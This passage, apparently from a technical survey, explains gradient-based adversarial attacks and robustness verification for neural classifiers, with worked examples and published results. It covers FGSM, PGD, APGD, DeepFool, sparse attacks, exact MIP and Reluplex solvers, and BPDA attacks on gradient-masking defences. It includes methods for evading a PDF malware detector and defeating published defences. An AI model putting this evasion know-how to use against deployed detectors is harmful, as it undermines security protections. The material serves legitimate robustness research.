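Only v_ki depends on the input i. The adversary computes the other factors once, from values saved while evaluating the network, and reuses them for every input. With 100 hidden units, evaluating the network takes about 307,000 multiplications, and computing the whole gradient takes about 307,000 more. Estimating the gradient by changing one input at a time would take about 940 million. In a deeper network, backpropagation repeats the same step layer by layer, so computing a gradient takes a small multiple of the computation for one evaluation, however many inputs there are. Backpropagation needs more memory than evaluation alone, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass uses them.

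*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts a backward pass as two forward passes, while Scionis and colleagues count it as one. A forward pass and its gradient together therefore take as much computation as two or three forward passes. Changing the inputs one by one takes at least a thousand times as much.

### Aligned signs and random signs

With an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary may move every input by ε, and has only to choose the signs. If it moves each input against the sign of its weight, the score of a linear classifier falls by

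ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the signs are chosen independently at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the standard deviation is ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂. In the running example, ‖w‖₁ ≈ 55.4 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, so the aligned step moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one.

The ratio of 55 is √d, the largest possible in this dimension, because all the weights have the same size. For normally distributed weights it would be about 44, and with only one nonzero weight it would be 1.

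The adversary doesn't need every sign to be right. A typical random pattern agrees with the best one on about 50.9% or 49.1% of the inputs. A pattern that agrees on 60% moves the score 11 times as far as a typical random one. Attacks that only estimate the gradient from scores rely on this tolerance for wrong signs.

The cancellation also helps explain why training on noisy images is a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one kind of network on handwritten digits with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the examples from a gradient attack, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on the attack's examples cut the error to 17.9%.

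### The fast gradient sign method

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the network as if it were linear around the original image and takes the best step for that linear function:

δ = ε sign(∇L(x)).

L is the loss, so the adversary changes the input to increase L. The method needs one gradient and changes every input feature with a nonzero derivative by the full perturbation budget.

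Within an ℓ2 budget, the best step for a linear function is ε∇L/‖∇L‖₂. Within an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts the entire change on the input with the largest derivative. That pixel soon reaches the limit of its valid range, so practical ℓ1 attacks spread each step over the inputs with the k largest derivatives, as *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes.

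FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that told threes from sevens, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget on all ten digits, the error rates were 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. The network assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong labels.

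They took this success as evidence that networks are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly. A network built from max(0, ·) units divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This rules out strict linearity but is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because the slope may change very little between regions. FGSM does miss adversarial examples, however. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool the network on some images, even with a very large ε.

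### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. PGD does this with the rule

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the closest point in the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection simply clips each input to the range from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε), where x is the original image. For an ℓ2 budget without pixel limits, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

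A function of two inputs is enough to show the difference from FGSM. Let u and v be the changes to the two inputs, with a budget of 1 for each, and let the score be

g(u, v) = 1.2 − u − 0.2v + 1.5uv.

The derivatives are −1 + 1.5v for u and −0.2 + 1.5u for v. Both are negative at the start, so FGSM raises both inputs to 1. There the score is 1.5, higher than the 1.2 it started from, because FGSM ignores the product uv. PGD with a step size of 0.5 notices the effect of the product after one step:

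| Step | (u, v) | Score | Derivatives | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | −1, −0.2 | u up, v up |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.975 | −0.25, 0.55 | u up, v down |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | −1, 1.3 | u up, v down |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | −0.45 | −1.75, 1.3 | u up, v down |

The third step would have taken u to 1.5, but the projection returned it to 1. The score is now negative, so the predicted label is wrong. A fourth step reaches (1, −1), where the score is −1.1, the lowest value within the budget.

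The result also depends on the starting point. From (−0.4, 0.8), PGD moves to (−0.9, 1) and then to (−1, 1), where the score is 0.5. Every allowed move from there raises the score, so the search gets stuck with the label still correct. PGD therefore usually starts from a random point within the budget and, if there is time, runs again from other random points.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this form of PGD the standard attack. They also used it for adversarial training, in which the network learns from PGD examples instead of the original images. The table gives the accuracy of the networks they trained this way, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

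| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

More steps may help partly because they let an input move farther. The MNIST steps had size 0.01, so an input could move by at most 0.4 in 40 steps, but one that started at one end of its range would have to move by 0.6 to reach the other.

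PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its step size is too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers, where PGD overtook FGSM only once the step size reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.1, a third of a 0.3 budget, while FGSM uses the whole budget in one step.

### Many starts, similar losses

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, so PGD could end up in a poor one. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, without outliers.

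The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above the loss of a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an adversary who uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand every such attack. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss could still exist. Their experiment limits how easily random starts could reach such maxima, since it would have found one with a probability of 95% if 3 in 100,000 starts led there. But in 3,072 dimensions, a region that contains an adversarial example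 can take up a far smaller fraction of the search space than that.

Restarts can still help when the maxima they reach have similar losses. An image near the threshold may keep its label at one maximum and lose it at another with only slightly higher loss. On MNIST, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to divide 12,000 forward and backward passes among several ℓ∞ attacks, and it allocated 8,700 of them to restarts. Their limit of 1,000 passes per run favoured more runs, but these could also have been runs aimed at particular wrong classes, which received only 100 passes.

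### Adapting the step size

A fixed step size can trap PGD in a cycle. In the two-input example, a search that starts from (0.4, 0.8) with a step size of 0.5 moves to (−0.1, 0.3), then back to (0.4, 0.8), and repeats these two steps forever. The score alternates between 1.12 and 1.195. If the adversary halves the step size at (0.4, 0.8), the search reaches a misclassified point, (1, −0.45), in five steps.

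Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated this repair in Auto-PGD (APGD). Its step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. Each update also keeps some of the direction of the previous one:

z = Π(x_t + η∇L(x_t)),

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_{t−1})).

For an ℓ∞ budget, the sign of the gradient takes the place of the gradient. The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which for 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size η if either condition holds:

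- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size didn't change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The cycle above would fail the first test because only every other step improves the objective. The large early steps explore the allowed set, and the small later ones refine the best point. The user sets only the number of steps.

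Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest.

The choice of loss made a larger difference. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein's alternative subtracts the largest other logit from the correct class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign. Logits of 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first, give −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the network's labels nor this loss, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.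 With the new loss, APGD lowered average robust accuracy to 48.53%.

More recent work continues to adjust the step size. *SORA* (2026) estimates it from the curvature of the loss. On some problems, extra steps add little. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss under ordinary PGD levelled off within 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget.

### Keeping the search among plausible inputs

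In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had already used almost the same loop as PGD. They minimised the classifier's discriminant function g, which is positive for inputs classified as malicious, subject to a limit on the distance from the original. They took gradient steps of fixed length and, whenever a step exceeded that limit, projected the point back onto the edge of the allowed set. They kept going after the label changed, because a defender can move the threshold slightly and catch an input that barely crosses the boundary.

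They worried that the gradient might lead somewhere the classifier had seen no training data. The value of g there is almost arbitrary, so the search may stall in a flat region where g is still positive. They therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples x₁, …, x_n:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖₁/h).

The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around x, h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. When λ = 0, the attack is plain gradient descent on g.

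They first demonstrated the method on handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images and tried to turn a three into a seven, changing the total brightness by 10 grey levels per step and at most 5,000 overall. With λ = 0, the classifier soon gave the wrong label, though the image looked little like a seven. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

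For the second experiment, on malware, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the adversary could only raise the counts, by up to 50 in total. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

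With full knowledge of a linear classifier, the adversary almost always succeeded after adding 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear classifier never changes, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the limit of 100 or the budget ran out. A support vector machine with a curved boundary took more added keywords to evade. The neural networks seemed much more robust, because the search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files.

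The networks had seemed robust largely because the search was failing. Their output was nearly flat away from the boundary, and once Biggio and colleagues set λ to 500, the density term gave the search a direction to follow and many more files evaded detection. The factor p(1 − p) in the gradient formula probably explains part of the failure. It is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, where each step barely changes the output and the algorithm stops too early. Descending on the value before the final sigmoid would have removed that factor, though not the similar factors of the hidden units. Later researchers call such failures gradient masking. For linear classifiers, the density term hindered the search by pulling it off the direct path.

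Biggio and colleagues then repeated the attacks for an adversary with limited knowledge, who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data. The adversary collected 100 separate files, labeled them with the target classifier, trained a substitute model on them and followed the substitute's gradient. Without the density term, this attack succeeded only slightly less often than the one with full knowledge.

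### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

An adversary who wants the smallest perturbation has no budget to project onto. DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead applies the exact solution for a linear classifier again and again. At the current point it replaces the network with its linear approximation and jumps to where that approximation reaches zero:

x_{t+1} = x_t − g(x_t)∇g(x_t)/‖∇g(x_t)‖₂².

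DeepFool stops when the label changes. Since the points may converge to the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%. With several classes, it computes a gradient for each, estimates the distance to every class's boundary and moves towards the nearest. In the ℓ∞ version, each input component changes by |g|/‖∇g‖₁, in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative.

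In the two-input example, the first jump goes to (1.15, 0.23), where the score is still 0.40, and the second goes to (1.25, 0.01), where the label is wrong. The perturbation has length 1.25, but the nearest boundary point, at about (0.77, −0.45), is only 0.89 from the starting point. DeepFool took its first and longest jump in the direction of the original gradient and did not shorten it afterwards. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and may miss the optimum.

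It performed well on real networks for its time. The table gives the perturbation's mean ℓ2 length relative to the image's, and the time per image. L-BFGS is the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | – |

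Comparing DeepFool with FGSM is rather unfair to FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. This suits an ℓ∞ attack but makes the perturbation larger than necessary in the ℓ2 norm. FGSM also used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative because both methods look for a small ℓ2 perturbation, and DeepFool found slightly smaller ones in a small fraction of the time.

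Newer minimum-norm attacks can shorten a perturbation after finding it. APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes its first radius from the same linear estimate of the boundary distance and then runs APGD within that radius. If it finds an adversarial example, it shrinks the radius towards the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far; otherwise it expands the radius. An earlier attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), draws new starting points at half its best result's distance from the original image.

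No single method performs best in every norm. When Scionis and colleagues' procedure chose from seven attacks, it used mostly APGDmin for ℓ1. For ℓ2, it combined APGDmin with ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, and a primal-dual method, which updates the perturbation and a multiplier together. For ℓ∞, it used APGDmin, a different primal-dual method and FMN, the source of APGDmin's changing radius.

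### Projecting during the search

An ℓ1 budget tends to produce a few large changes, which are easy to see. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap c on the change to each input. The projection onto the budget and the cap reduces every change by the same amount λ, sets those smaller than λ to zero, and clips the rest at c and at the pixel limits. A one-dimensional search finds the λ that meets the ℓ1 budget.

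If the proposed changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, with a total budget of 0.7 and a cap of 0.4 on each change, the projection with λ = 0.1 gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which uses the whole budget. Ignoring the cap at first would give 0.55, 0.15 and 0, and then clipping the first change to 0.4 would leave 0.15 of the budget unused.

On networks with standard training, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success. Projecting during the search instead of clipping the finished perturbation raised the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. Uncapped attacks therefore often make larger changes than they need to succeed. The cap's effect varied more on adversarially trained networks.

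### Changing only a few inputs

The ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed inputs, is harder for gradient methods. A change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1, so the norm has no useful slope. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with the smooth function

Σ_i δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The function maps a change of 0.3 to 0.99, a change of 0.01 to 0.09, and no change to 0. The attack adds this function, divided by d, to a loss that is at least 1 while the predicted label is right and 0 once it is wrong. The search therefore changes the label first and improves sparsity afterwards, with no weight c to tune. After each gradient step, the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the example is misclassified and falls otherwise.

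Against the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 inputs, compared with 52 for FMN and 34 for a slower attack that starts from an input with the wrong label. On one ImageNet model, the slower attack needed 14 changes and 205 seconds per image, while σ-zero needed 13 changes and 2.8 seconds. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the smoothing idea to whole pixels and groups of pixels, and proves that its search converges to a stationary point, which may be only a local optimum.

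The gradient's local accuracy is of limited use when an adversary may replace whole pixels with any colour, because the smallest useful change is large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the change in score predicted by the gradient for each added pixel with the true change. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

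The paper's attack, GRS, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest moves. At each step it swaps some of the changed pixels for new ones:

1. It picks new pixels at random, favouring those for which the gradient predicts a large effect.
2. It sets each new pixel to an extreme colour, using the signs of the gradient.
3. It picks the pixels to restore in a similar way, but follows the gradient more closely, because its predictions are often more reliable for pixels already changed.
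4. It keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again.

This method is accept-or-reject random search in which the gradient biases the random choices. The paper calculates how much the acceptance test helps in a simplified model with 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful. The adversary may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information, a search that accepts every move succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

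Real networks show the same weakness. Sparse PGD, a gradient attack that accepts every step, left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified on two models trained to resist it, while a random search that did not use the gradient left only 35% to 61%. On one ImageNet model, sparse PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 30.5% correctly classified compared with 40.3% for random search. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS beat an ensemble of both kinds of attack or came within one percentage point of it. GRS used 3 units of computation per image, while the ensemble needs up to 7.

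In the same paper, σ-zero left at least 1.8 times as many images correctly classified as the ensemble did on the robust CIFAR-10 models, although Cinà and colleagues had found it stronger than each of the ensemble's members in nearly all their tests. The two papers used different test conditions. Cinà and colleagues counted changes to individual colour values and allowed 1,000 gradient steps, while the later paper counted changes to whole pixels, gave the ensemble's members 10,000 iterations, and counted an image as a success for the ensemble if any member could fool the model on it.

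## How close gradient search comes to the true optimum, and when it fails

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.6, the boundary distance r is at most 0.6. The true value could be 0.59 or 0.1, and running the same attack longer may not settle which. Judging how tight the bound is requires the exact distance, or at least a proven lower bound. Both can be computed for networks built from ReLUs, the max(0, ·) units of the earlier examples, although the exact distance can take an enormous amount of computation.

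### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer programme

In a mixed-integer programme, some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. A ReLU computes y = max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute limits l and u such that s stays between them for every allowed perturbation. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and y = s. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

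y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a.

The constraints force y = s when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. They are all linear, so once the solver has fixed every a, the remaining problem is a linear programme (for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances) that it can solve exactly.

In the earlier one-input network, g(z) = 3 − z − max(0, −1 − 3z), gradient search from z = 0 ended at z = 3 and missed the closer adversarial example at z = −2. An exact solver avoids this local optimum by checking the cases where the unit is off and on. With the unit off, the score is 3 − z, which reaches zero at z = 3. With the unit on, the score is 4 + 2z, which reaches zero at z = −2. The boundary distance from z = 0 is therefore 2.

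A network with n unstable units has up to 2^n cases, and solvers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. They first let every a take any value between 0 and 1. The answer to this relaxed problem is a lower bound on the true distance. If the lower bound for a group of cases is larger than the distance of a known adversarial example, the solver discards the group. If not, it splits the group in two by fixing one a at 0 or 1, and examines each half separately.

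The proven distance and the solving time both depend on how tight l and u are. In the one-input network, solving the relaxed problem proves a distance of at least 0.73 when z is bounded between −2.2 and 2.2, but proves nothing when the bounds are −3 and 3. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, which rose to 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with a looser, symmetric range.

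### Why exact search is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems in worst-case time that grows only polynomially with their size.

The difficulty arises because a network can contain a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". To turn this into a search for an adversarial example, let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Start with every input at 0.5, and allow an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The score is the sum of the following terms, minus ½:

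- for each clause, a ReLU that equals 1 when the clause fails, such as max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) for the clause above;
- for each variable, x_i − max(0, 2x_i − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

If some setting satisfies every clause, the score there is −½ and the label is wrong. Otherwise, the score never falls below ½. An attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would therefore solve 3-SAT.

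*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an annual competition for neural network verifiers. One test uses 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. A simple baseline tool that searches with PGD found solutions to 34 of the 50 satisfiable formulas. Four verifiers found solutions to all 50 and proved that the other 50 formulas have none.

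Ordinary networks are usually easier to solve than the worst case, because most of their units are stable within a small budget. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs. One, trained to be easy to certify, had 121 unstable units per image on average and took 3.5 seconds to solve. The other, trained on PGD examples, had 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds. Even 2^121 cases are too many to check one by one, so the solver evidently discards nearly all of them.

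### Gradient attacks against exact answers

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close a gradient attack comes to finding the nearest adversarial example. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and ten images, targeting all nine wrong labels for each image. For each of the 90 searches, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used the Reluplex solver to look for a closer adversarial example by binary search on the distance, stopping when the remaining interval was narrower than 0.001.

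Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches in the ℓ∞ norm. In those cases, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Reluplex improved on the attack by an average of 11.6%, both in these searches and in the 81 it finished on an adversarially trained version of the network.

Individual errors were larger. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result, because gradient descent started in the wrong direction and settled in a poor local minimum. Random starting steps didn't help much. A small first step towards the true solution did, but an adversary would need to know the solution already to take it.

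An average error of 12% in distance can change the result of an evaluation that counts successes at a fixed budget. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.095 and the attack overshoots by 12%, it ends at 0.106 and fails at a budget of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest perturbation was close to the budget.

They ran PGD and their exact solver on the whole MNIST test set. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassifies somewhere within the ℓ∞ budget, including those it misclassifies without an attack. The last column excludes those images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed.

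| Network | Budget | PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, trained for certification | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Same design and training method | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Same design and training method | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Same design and training method | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

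PGD missed about one in nine vulnerable images even in the first rows, where comparing only the overall error rates makes it look accurate. At the largest budget it missed more than two in five. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and a budget of 8/255, it missed at least 18%, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. Later attacks with adaptive step sizes would probably miss fewer.

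The 2026 competition allows a rougher comparison on larger networks. On its CIFAR-100 benchmark, the PGD baseline found adversarial examples for 33 images, the same number as the best verifiers. On TinyImageNet, it found 35 and the best verifier found 39. These results are encouraging for PGD, but no verifier settled more than 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, and the unsettled cases may have adversarial examples that no tool found. PGD did much worse on SoundnessBench, which contains adversarial examples designed to be hard for PGD to find. The baseline found none of them, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45.

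Exact solvers are also useful for testing defences. Carlini and colleagues compared 35 searches that Reluplex finished on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The true minimum distance averaged 0.039 on the ordinary network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, which is 4.2 times as large. Adversarial training had therefore moved the decision boundary farther away, at least for these images, rather than only making it harder for gradient attacks to find.

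### Lower bounds and the size of network a verifier can handle

A verifier can save time by solving only the relaxed problem, without splitting it into cases. This still gives a valid lower bound on r, but often a loose one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such bounds with PGD's upper bounds on ten MNIST images and found that PGD's were 1.5 to 5 times as large for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Most of this gap probably comes from the lower bound, since Carlini and Wagner's attack ended only about 12% from the true minimum on a small network. Tjeng and colleagues also found loose lower bounds on small networks, where the best certified ℓ∞ bound was less than half the true distance.

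The strongest verifiers now combine splitting with fast relaxed bounds computed on graphics processors. Eight teams competed in the 2025 round of the annual verification competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 round had 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won, and Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second.

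The table gives the size of some of the 2026 networks and the share of cases that α,β-CROWN settled with either a proof or an adversarial example.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
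| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark has only 18 cases, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, however, leave out the images that a simple relaxed bound could verify, so 80% and 88.5% understate what the verifier can do on ordinary test images.

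The transformers were harder even though they were small and the perturbation budget was only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example. They warn that this makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a verifier's proofs are correct.

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, with 300 ReLUs each, are now routine to verify. Verifying them once took anywhere from seconds to days. In 2026, even the fifth-placed tool on the benchmark for these networks settled 183 of 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each.

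### Ranking attacks under an equal budget

For most image networks, engineers still don't know the true optimum, so they compare attacks with one another. These comparisons are often unfair because the attacks use different amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

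The optimality score compares the perturbations an attack finds with the shortest that any of the attacks found for each image. An attack that always matched the best known distance would score 100%. Suppose the best distances for three images are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one attack finds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With the best distances, robust accuracy reaches zero at a budget of 0.6. The area under the accuracy curve up to that budget is 0.4 for the best distances and 0.433 for the attack, so the attack's score is (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4), or 83%.

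| Norm | Top attack on CIFAR-10 | Top attack on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with chosen wrong labels, 97.6% | APGD with chosen wrong labels, 99.2% |

PDPGD is a primal-dual method, and DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction. The top attacks had similar scores. In the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD tied with DDN, and the fifth-placed attack scored 90.8%. Older and simpler attacks scored much lower, with FGSM at 63% and DeepFool at 47% in the ℓ∞ norm. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size. Several of the benchmark's designers also designed σ-zero, but it led by a large margin, with the next ℓ0 attack scoring 85.3% on CIFAR-10.

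The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the ℓ1 norm with its original code, but only 26% with another library's version. By default, that version restarted the search five times, using up the allowed passes before trying smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy and scored 39.1% in the ℓ∞ norm. A different library's version scored 97% with the scale-free loss that Croce and Hein had introduced to keep gradients from vanishing.

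*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends AttackBench for choosing a reliable attack, and new attacks are still being added to the benchmark's leaderboard. But the score measures how close an attack comes to the best known result, which may be far from the true minimum. If every attack tested relied on uninformative gradients, the best of them would still score close to 100%.

### When a model hides its gradients

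Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless without removing its adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences that do this by design in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and found three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the model contains a step that has no useful derivative.
- Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the model makes random choices.
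- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, so that the derivative shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

Rounding the inputs is the simplest way to shatter a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each of the linear classifier's 3,072 inputs to the nearest sixteenth. A tiny change to an input almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But if the adversary shifts every input by 0.01 against the sign of its weight, about 490 of them round to a different sixteenth. Each of these lowers the score by 0.0011, for a total of about 0.55. If the score started at 0.5, this typically flips the label, as the same perturbation would without the defence.

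To find this perturbation, the adversary runs the model normally but ignores the rounding step during the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but keeps the real step when evaluating the model. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

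Against random defences, attackers use expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random choices. Against defences with long computations, they either use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to bypass the computation when calculating the gradient, or search over a new variable that maps to inputs the defence leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows accuracy under the attack a defence's designers used, where the paper gives a comparable figure, and under the new attack.

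| Defence | Data | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Transforming the input, e.g. by rebuilding it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | – | 55% |

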